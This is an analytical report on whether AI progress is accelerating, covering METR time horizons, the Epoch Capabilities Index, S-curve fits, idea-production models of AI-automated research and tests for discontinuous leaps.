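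Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from how long people take on tasks. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a more skilled person takes a constant fraction of the time that a less skilled one does. For example, METR's staff were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's own code. If Lewis is right, an AI that can handle tasks of steadily increasing difficulty will complete exponentially longer tasks.

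One argument for measuring capability by time horizon is that employers pay for time, so a model that handles tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis finds this reasonable but thinks the link between task length and value is loose. While the time horizon grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers went from finding a 20% slowdown with AI to finding, with many caveats, a speedup of about the same size.

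Without a unit of capability, we can still say which of two models is better at a given set of tasks, and often which of two gaps is larger if the difference is obvious. We can also record when a model first completes a particular project, or use quantities that have their own units, such as revenue or the number of security incidents. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary.

Stretching a benchmark's scale also leaves the compute-equivalent gain unchanged, because the gain depends only on when two methods match, and models that tie on the original scale still tie on the new one. Researchers can therefore measure how much extra compute an idea is equivalent to even if they cannot say how much more capable it makes a model, although the result still depends on the benchmark.

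### The faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It fitted the leading models' scores with two straight lines that meet at a break, and chose the break date that gave the best fit. The later line rises by about 15 points a year, so the earlier one rises by about eight.

The usual explanation for the break is reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The models released in between, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were not reasoning models, so the timing fits only roughly. This is only a weak objection, because the estimated date depends on so few models that it could easily be off by several months.

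The kinds of tasks that improved are better evidence. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures, all centered on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration in WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed one.

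If reasoning models explain the faster pace, they would also have to explain why it lasted. A single improvement worth ten times the training compute, the estimate given earlier for reasoning models, would raise the scores once and leave the later slope unchanged. To keep the slope steeper, developers have to keep adding reinforcement learning, longer answers or better methods. In October 2025, Ord thought that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over. Epoch's estimate with data up to September 2026 is still about 14 points a year, so either reinforcement learning kept producing gains for longer than he expected or other improvements took over.

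Lewis suggests instead that the acceleration comes partly from the tests. METR's original set combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time of the apparent break. Longer tasks probably separate models more sharply, as in the earlier example with 20 steps, so steadily improving models would seem to speed up when they reached them. Similarly, most benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

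One odd result supports this. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in METR's data lowers its horizon by about 25%. METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together, and removing the short-task failures makes that curve steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't independently confirm the acceleration, because both may have the same flaw. The WeirdML result is consistent with both explanations. Someone who credits reinforcement learning would expect no acceleration there, and so would Lewis, because WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. A better test would be to run models from before and after 2024 on tasks that separate them equally well at every level of difficulty.

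### S-curves instead of an exponential

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a slowdown fits METR's time-horizon data about as well as an exponential does. They used METR's original tasks and 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a single S-curve to the models' time horizons and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025.

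They also proposed a model with separate S-curves for base models and reasoning:

h = γ₁ × B(d) × (1 + γ₂ × R(d))

In this formula, d is the release date, B is the quality of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Growth in B starts to slow in November 2024, and growth in R in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. The explanation is that larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning took over when scaling them up further became too expensive. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would stall.

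The sample is very small for this purpose. Only three of the 15 AI models came out after June 2025, and the statistical model with two S-curves has at least six adjustable numbers. METR rejects S-curves because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

The measure of fit also favors the S-curve. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the single S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Because the errors are in minutes, those on long horizons tend to count most. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% gives a squared error of about 300, while guessing ten minutes for a model with a one-minute horizon gives only 81. A curve can therefore score well by passing close to the last few models, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives early models equal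 weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they had no later models to test their curves on. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

Later models have risen well above both curves. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so the single S-curve implies a ceiling of double these horizons, or roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks in December 2025, two months before the preprint appeared, but was not among its 15 models.

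The model with two S-curves allows more growth. Extending METR's seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of about six and a half hours in July 2026. After its inflection point, reasoning could at most double the horizon, so the forecast would level off at about 13 hours. Opus 4.6 came close to that in February, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is about three times as long. The figures come from different sets of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

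The idea behind the model could still be right. Ge and colleagues prove that if capability is the product of several S-curves that start at different times, it grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In their simplified version, each technology that has not yet matured adds the same amount to the growth rate, so the rate falls as each one matures. Steady exponential growth requires a new technology to replace each one that matures. A third S-curve could explain the progress of 2026, but if it is always possible to add another, the model no longer predicts when the plateau will come.

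This account gives ideas an important role but, like the earlier example of one idea a year, needs only a constant supply of them.

### Exponential growth without new ideas

Capability can grow exponentially without any new ideas as long as compute grows exponentially. Suppose the horizon is proportional to E^m, where E is effective compute. In the Epoch estimates that Ord used, E grew twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings, two of which came from training compute. In METR's long-run trend, the horizon doubles about 1.9 times a year, which makes m about 0.52. Without better algorithms, the growth in training compute would still have doubled the horizon about every 12 months, instead of every six and a half.

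Exponential growth in the time horizon is therefore weak evidence that insight compounds. An acceleration would be more relevant if compute did not cause it. If the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, its 90% faster growth means that effective compute grew about 112-fold a year instead of 12-fold. With training compute still growing 4-fold a year, methods would have had to improve 28-fold a year. That is within Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold but well above his best guess of 10-fold. This calculation also leaves out the compute used to produce each answer, which is far greater for reasoning models and accounts for some of the gain.

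A more recent acceleration is harder to explain by compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If the higher rate lasts, the time horizon should grow faster than its earlier exponential trend.

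The estimate depends on the choice of data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate afterward, could explain the data from public models alone. METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

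Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ruling out training compute also leaves several other possible causes, including bigger budgets, which can speed up discovery without any compounding. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

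## Whether each new idea speeds the discovery of the next

Economists separate the effect of bigger research budgets from the help that earlier ideas give by using a formula with one term for research effort and another for how much researchers have already discovered. The same formula can describe what would happen if AI took over the research.

### A formula for producing ideas

Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half the training compute to reach the same capability. Let R be research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

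growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^-β

The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises each year, and δ is a constant. λ is usually 1 or less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers. β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

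Earlier ideas can help people find new ones without speeding up percentage growth. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, then by the time A has quadrupled, it rises twice as much each year as it did at the start, so the earlier ideas have helped. But because A is four times as large, its percentage growth has halved. Earlier ideas would speed up percentage growth by themselves only if β were negative.

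The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the number of doublings of A that researchers get for each doubling of their cumulative effort. It matters most if AI does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the formula gives these results:

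| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

An r above 1 corresponds to Yudkowsky's *k* above 1. With an r of 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 7.7 years, which no real process could achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an analysis published by Forethought, notes that the formula omits the time it takes to build and test each new system before it can help with the next. Unless that time quickly falls toward zero, growth can be faster than exponential but never produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

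### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, steady growth in these industries has required ever more research. Across the economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years, so research effort has to grow by about 5% a year to keep progress from slowing.

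AI seems to follow the same pattern, but much faster. Workforces at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, according to figures collected in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If efficiency improved at a roughly steady rate while the workforce more than doubled every year, a company that hired no one would have seen its progress slow. Tadepalli points out that people can find each idea only once, and that AI researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

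The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also fitted a model to AI research and concluded that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. In their data, each unit of progress has cost more than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion.

This counts against the compounding thesis for human researchers. But a positive β does not rule out compounding through AI, which requires only that r exceed 1. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input, both measured in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each grew about threefold a year, which gives an r of 1.

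That result is very sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year would raise r to 2.1, and his range of 2-fold to 50-fold would put r between 0.6 and 3.6. Accounting for the scale-dependent gains described earlier would lower r, because those gains would stop growing if compute did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pre-training progress is about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale, which would make r about 0.8 and 0.4 respectively.

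### Whether breakthroughs use up other ideas

Ideas might also get harder to find because researchers all look in the same place. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally the field's attention was spread across keywords, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets the same attention and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient barely moved until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. It did not rise like this after AlexNet in 2012.

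Researchers also moved toward AI. Of about 919,000 moves between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. This is partly to be expected, since AI already accounted for 40% of the papers in 2017 and over 55% by 2025.

Lu and colleagues counted a noun as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and declined after each jump. The number of nouns in use rose toward a ceiling after each breakthrough and later fell below it. The drop was slight after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. The number has begun to bend downward again since large language models took off in 2022, but Lu and colleagues say they need more years of data to be sure.

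Their explanation goes well beyond these measurements. They propose that the next breakthrough has to combine ideas that the current approach has not absorbed, so a more successful breakthrough, which draws in more of the field, leaves fewer ideas for the next one. Neural networks show why neglected ideas can matter, since for decades most of the field had discarded them and only a minority worked on them.

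The data show that attention narrowed, but not that this made discovery harder. A noun can disappear because researchers have settled on one name for a method, and a new noun may be only a product name. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether researchers found fewer ways to save compute, and three breakthroughs are too few to show that narrow attention delays the next one. Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, also warns that the narrowing is not evidence that AI models are improving more slowly. The Epoch index rose faster after 2024, while attention was still narrowing, but budgets were also growing.

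If the hypothesis is right, the usual formula leaves out how varied researchers' approaches are. β describes how difficult the remaining ideas are to find, whoever is looking, but ten thousand people who pursue one approach search less widely than they would if they pursued different ones. The pace of discovery would then depend partly on how research is organized. A lack of variety could also be a problem when AI systems do the research, since a million copies of one model may have less varied ideas than a million people.

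### Four estimates of the loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI has fully automated AI research. They compare how fast software has improved in several fields with how fast research input grew, and get values of r from about 1 to 4. They conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Tadepalli lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 to 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Of these, only the language model estimate has an uncertainty range that excludes 1.

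Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep progress from slowing once outside resources stop growing. With an r of 1, every doubling of efficiency would have to double research effort. In Epoch AI's data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether this condition is met by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Meeting the condition over those 16 points would take a nearly twelvefold increase in research effort. In a survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that its models made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. That is a little over half the increase per point that the condition requires, and Cunningham and colleagues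 think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit. They also expect the benefit per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Small changes to the inputs could move their conclusion in either direction. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the reported 9% is enough. But a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. If those were the true gains over the same 16 points, the loop would be roughly 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

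Naam reached a similar answer in September 2026, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he calls this calibration tentative. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but doubts that this would lead to runaway growth unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

Tadepalli's estimate is the most detailed. He objects that the usual formula lets numbers make up for ability, so that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion in his model requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress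 if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

Efficiency here refers to running AI, not training it, because the computing each AI researcher uses determines how many the chips can support. Tadepalli settles on 2.5-fold efficiency growth a year, based on four estimates. Compared with the growth in research staff, this gives a return of 1.07, barely above the required 1.

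He calculates the return for capability from METR's time horizon. Based on how long METR's tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work people still do. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, not to reflect how likely each value is. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

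The estimate of the capability return may be too high, because METR's tasks are easier to automate than real research. Tadepalli assumes that the required success rate doesn't matter, which fits METR's tasks but not OpenAI's internal research tasks. The figures given earlier for OpenAI's tasks imply a capability return of about 3 at 50% success but only 0.6 at 80%, which is too low for an explosion. The 80% figures are rough, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on how reliable an AI has to be before it can replace a researcher.

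### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What AI contributes to research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | all of it | r of about 1 to 4 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | as much as Anthropic's engineers report | a little over half the strength needed |
| Naam | as much as current data suggest | a tenth to a fifth of the strength needed |
| Tadepalli | a growing share, but never all | an explosion in 49% of draws |

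These results conflict less than they seem. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli both put the return to research effort close to 1, which is also the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about how far AI has replaced people. Eth and Davidson can assume that research effort doubles whenever efficiency does because their scenario has no people left to slow it down. Today people still do much of the work, so doubling efficiency increases research effort by less. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough after full automation.

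Naam also thinks the gains from running more AI researchers are small. In a second post, he points out that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, research output doubles when the number of researchers doubles. In a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues, software improves about 2.6 times as fast. Naam argues that experiments with groups of AI agents show much smaller gains, with returns that are logarithmic or worse when the agents work together on hard problems. If every tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount to research output, the loop cannot sustain itself as ideas get harder to find.

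But his evidence concerns how hard a problem a group of agents can solve, so it may not apply to all AI research. A company with many unrelated ideas to test can give each agent a different one, and Naam accepts that work on independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents. His objection is strongest for conceptual breakthroughs, which he expects the loop to need. It also affects the historical estimates of r, which are based on people with different training and interests. Those estimates will be too high if copies of one model duplicate more of each other's work than people do.

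Cunningham and colleagues add that a loop could sustain itself for a while and then stall. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part a hundred times more efficient, total compute falls by only about half, because the other part still uses as much as before. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, better programming can at most double its speed. A short burst of fast progress therefore wouldn't prove that the loop can keep going.

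All of this assumes fixed hardware. Forethought argues that even if the software loop is too weak by itself, AI might also improve chip design and then chip production. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and data. They expect these larger loops to be slower. Progress could then compound, but through ideas and scale together.

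### Whether experiments limit the loop

Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments. A company with a million AI researchers but no additional chips might therefore have many ideas it cannot test.

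A simple version of this argument splits research input into labor, L, and compute for experiments, E:

R = L^a × E^(1−a)

If E stays fixed while AI labor grows in proportion to efficiency, R grows only as A^a. The loop then requires r to be above 1/a, not just above 1. In a company that divides its budget efficiently, a equals labor's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is roughly equal to that share, r would have to exceed about 3, which is higher than most published estimates. If labor and experiments cannot replace each other at all, extra labor adds nothing once all the chips are in use.

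Nobody knows how well research labor and compute can replace each other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in wages and compute prices, but their results ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model but calls them one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed capability, a doubling of efficiency lets them run twice as many tests on the same chips, and the compute bottleneck largely disappears. But if they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones, a useful experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Ideas like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute, are the hardest to judge from small tests, so the more progress depends on such ideas, the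 more insight depends on scale.

The other reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. Suppose 2 out of every 100 proposed changes work. Someone who tests them at random needs 50 experiments on average for each success, while someone who can pick a set in which 10% work needs 10. Better judgment would then help as much as having five times the compute for experiments. Even perfect judgment would require one experiment for each success, so the gain is limited, but it could be as large as 50-fold.

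Tadepalli's model omits this possibility too. He treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, although other forecasters expect such judgment to drive an explosion. His omissions therefore bias the result in opposite directions, and their net effect is unclear.

Some evidence suggests that AI judgment is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff and reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and the result doesn't show how many experiments the better choices would save. Independent researchers have found that AI systems still have weaknesses in both choosing research problems and carrying out the work.

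Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models failed to add four-digit numbers in 2023 and OpenAI has since announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks both fields still have many easy discoveries for a sufficiently persistent system to make. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while checking an idea about training may require another training run. The comparison works best for AI research that takes little computation to check, such as making existing programs run faster.

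### What the laboratories report

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from AI companies. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also rates its models as collaborating on or leading more than 90% of its research and development tasks, but reports no cases of AI completing such work autonomously. In an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing, quoted in the newsletter essay *Iron Makes Iron*, the company said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

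OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

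Most of these figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful research. Naam cites OpenAI data in which tokens per researcher grew 124-fold but the number of experiments grew only 1.6-fold, and he takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. The same pattern could also appear if the agents were waiting for chips, or if they had chosen better experiments instead of running more. The number of experiments is therefore not enough to tell whether new ideas do little to speed the next ones or whether a lack of compute is holding them back.

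METR's assessment of Anthropic relies on the company's private data but measures results instead of activity. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration. Without AI's help, progress would then have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Critics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind speaking for themselves, replied that the public evidence lacks rigor or that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out only training compute as the cause, but Anthropic also needs compute to run experiments and the AI systems that do research.

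If METR's guess is right, the results of earlier research are now helping people find new ideas faster, which is the central claim of the compounding thesis. But this feedback loop has not yet run on fixed resources, and Claude's usefulness as a researcher comes from the compute used to train it as well as the ideas behind it.

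## How to test for a leap

The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration is hard to settle partly because both sides picked their evidence after seeing the results. People who think that ideas produce leaps could avoid this by agreeing on a test in advance. It would have four steps:

1. Choose the measure, its scale and the size of jump that would count as a leap.
2. Forecast the next result from its compute and from the usual rate of improvement in methods.
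3. Subtract the forecast from the actual result.
4. Train models with the old and the new method at several equal levels of compute.

The forecast has to include compute, because if it were based on time alone, gains from extra compute would look like gains from new ideas. If each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model with four times the compute of its predecessor should score about 9 points higher without any new ideas.

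An excess means little unless it is larger than the usual forecasting error. Epoch AI estimated that error by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of a record and checking how well each one predicted the following months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI then added one more result to the early part and repeated the process.

The last step tests whether a jump came from a new idea or from crossing a threshold. If the old method makes the same jump when it gets more compute, the jump was already on the old method's curve. Researchers need to compare the methods at several levels of compute because an idea's value can change with scale, as the Transformer's did. They also need to tune both methods equally carefully and train them on the same text. If a larger model wrote or selected that text, the total compute should include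 that model's.

The three positions in this report predict different results:

| | Ideas produce leaps | Compute and data drive progress | Returns diminish steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable measure | a broad range of skills | loss, or a score that has followed compute | gain per tenfold increase in compute |
| Forecast | far too low when a major new method arrives | about right | about right, with each equal gain costing many times more than the last |
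| Excess | large, and in many skills at once | small, or limited to a few skills | small, and soon used up |
| Rerun at equal compute | the new method is far ahead, and the old one cannot realistically catch up | much of the apparent jump disappears | the new method saves a constant factor, but its curve is just as flat |
| Evidence against | the old method catches up with a little more compute | a large excess remains at equal compute | the new method's curve is much steeper |

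The last two positions lead to nearly the same forecast, so a leap would count against both, but the absence of one would not favor either over the other. The test also provides little evidence about compounding, since a single leap could come from a lucky discovery.

Only a few companies can afford to rerun the largest models, and they rarely publish such comparisons. Most public arguments about leaps therefore stop at the third step. They can show that something unusual happened, but not whether an idea caused it.

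### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts has looked for leaps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / previous yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the years that have passed, a century without progress followed by a sudden catch-up to the old trend does not count as a discontinuity.

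The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred years. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a real departure from it. When progress seems to have sped up permanently, the group usually waits for a second jump in a row before adopting the faster rate as the new baseline.

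AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies this method to 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust ones. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

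These figures overstate how common leaps are, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. It studied two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in the ImageNet competition, and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. AlexNet's failure to reach that threshold on ImageNet is weak evidence against leaps, though, because the earlier trend covered only two years.

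Whether a leap appeared depended heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive energy per weight, but they do not seem to have clearly improved the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as ship size, but in none of the six measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Six is a small number, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about a leap on a single benchmark.

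The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter even more. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if the size of Royal Navy ships had been growing exponentially. If the growth was hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate itself kept rising, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

### How far ahead the first reasoning model was

The same problem appears with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On one version of the ECI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-preview 135.9 in September 2024. The first two scores give a rate of about 3.3 points a year. At that rate, the best score should have risen by about 0.8 points in the 12 weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, but it rose by 5.9. The excess of 5.1 points equals about a year and a half of progress at the earlier rate.

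Other baselines give much smaller discontinuities:

| Baseline | Points a year | Excess | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 5.1 points | 19 months |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 4.5 points | 9 months |
| Best models before April 2024 | 8 | 4.1 points | 6 months |
| Best models after April 2024 | 15 | 2.4 points | 2 months |

The rate of 15 points a year is the wrong baseline for deciding whether o1-preview was a surprise in September 2024, because Epoch AI estimated it largely from models that came out later. It can be used instead to test whether o1-preview stood out from the faster trend that followed. The other estimates are also flawed, because the rate of 3.3 depends on only two models and the rate of 8 uses scores going back to 2021, of which Epoch AI warns that those from before 2023 are very uncertain.

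Errors in the scores also make the size of a leap uncertain. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview, a score of 136.6, with a 90% range of 133.0 to 138.0. Measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that range corresponds to a discontinuity of between eight months and a little over two years of progress at 3.3 points a year.

GPT-4's score matters as much. The website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, puts it at 122. If the other two scores stayed the same, that would nearly double the earlier rate and shrink o1-preview's lead to about eight months. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI also introduced a new statistical model for the ECI in November 2026, partly to estimate uncertainty better. Anyone who chooses a measure in advance should therefore also specify its version.

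None of these results comes close to a ten-year discontinuity, but that threshold is probably too high for a field that moves this fast. At 3.3 points a year, a discontinuity of that size in September 2024 would have required a jump of about 34 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three years later.

The change in slope mattered more than the first jump. Of the eight kinds of curve Epoch AI compared, the one that worked best on three of four measures used separate lines for models with and without reasoning. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, their best scores have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. At those rates, the steeper slope would add as much as o1-preview's initial jump in about eight months.

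### Testing for a change in slope

A statistical break test checks whether a trend has changed slope or level by more than chance would explain. The standard version, the Chow test, fits one line to all the results and then separate lines to the results before and after a chosen date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit well enough to justify the extra numbers:

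F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of the squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the same sum for the two lines, and n is the number of models. A large F means that splitting the data removes much more error than you'd expect from the two extra numbers alone.

If nobody knows the date of the break, researchers try every possible date and keep the largest F. This makes false alarms more likely, because some date will usually look special by chance. To correct for this, they can simulate many series without a break, search each one in the same way, and count how often the largest F is at least as high as the one from the real data.

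*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies this test to a benchmark of how well AI models plan research. The model being tested proposes experiments on eight AI research tasks and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics chip. At least two human experts also tried each task under the same limits, and their best attempt became the standard of comparison.

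The researchers reported two measures. The compute multiplier is how many times less computing a model needs for its experiments to match an expert's result. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

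| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Chance of so large an F without a break | less than 0.1% | 12% |
| Doubling time | 14 months before December 2025, 3 months after | 14.6 months throughout |

For the compute multiplier, the single line left 18% of the variation among the 17 leading models unexplained, and the two lines left 4%. Putting these rounded figures into the formula gives an F of about 23, close to the exact result. The break fit best at December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. For the performance multiplier, the largest F fell on the same date but was not statistically significant.

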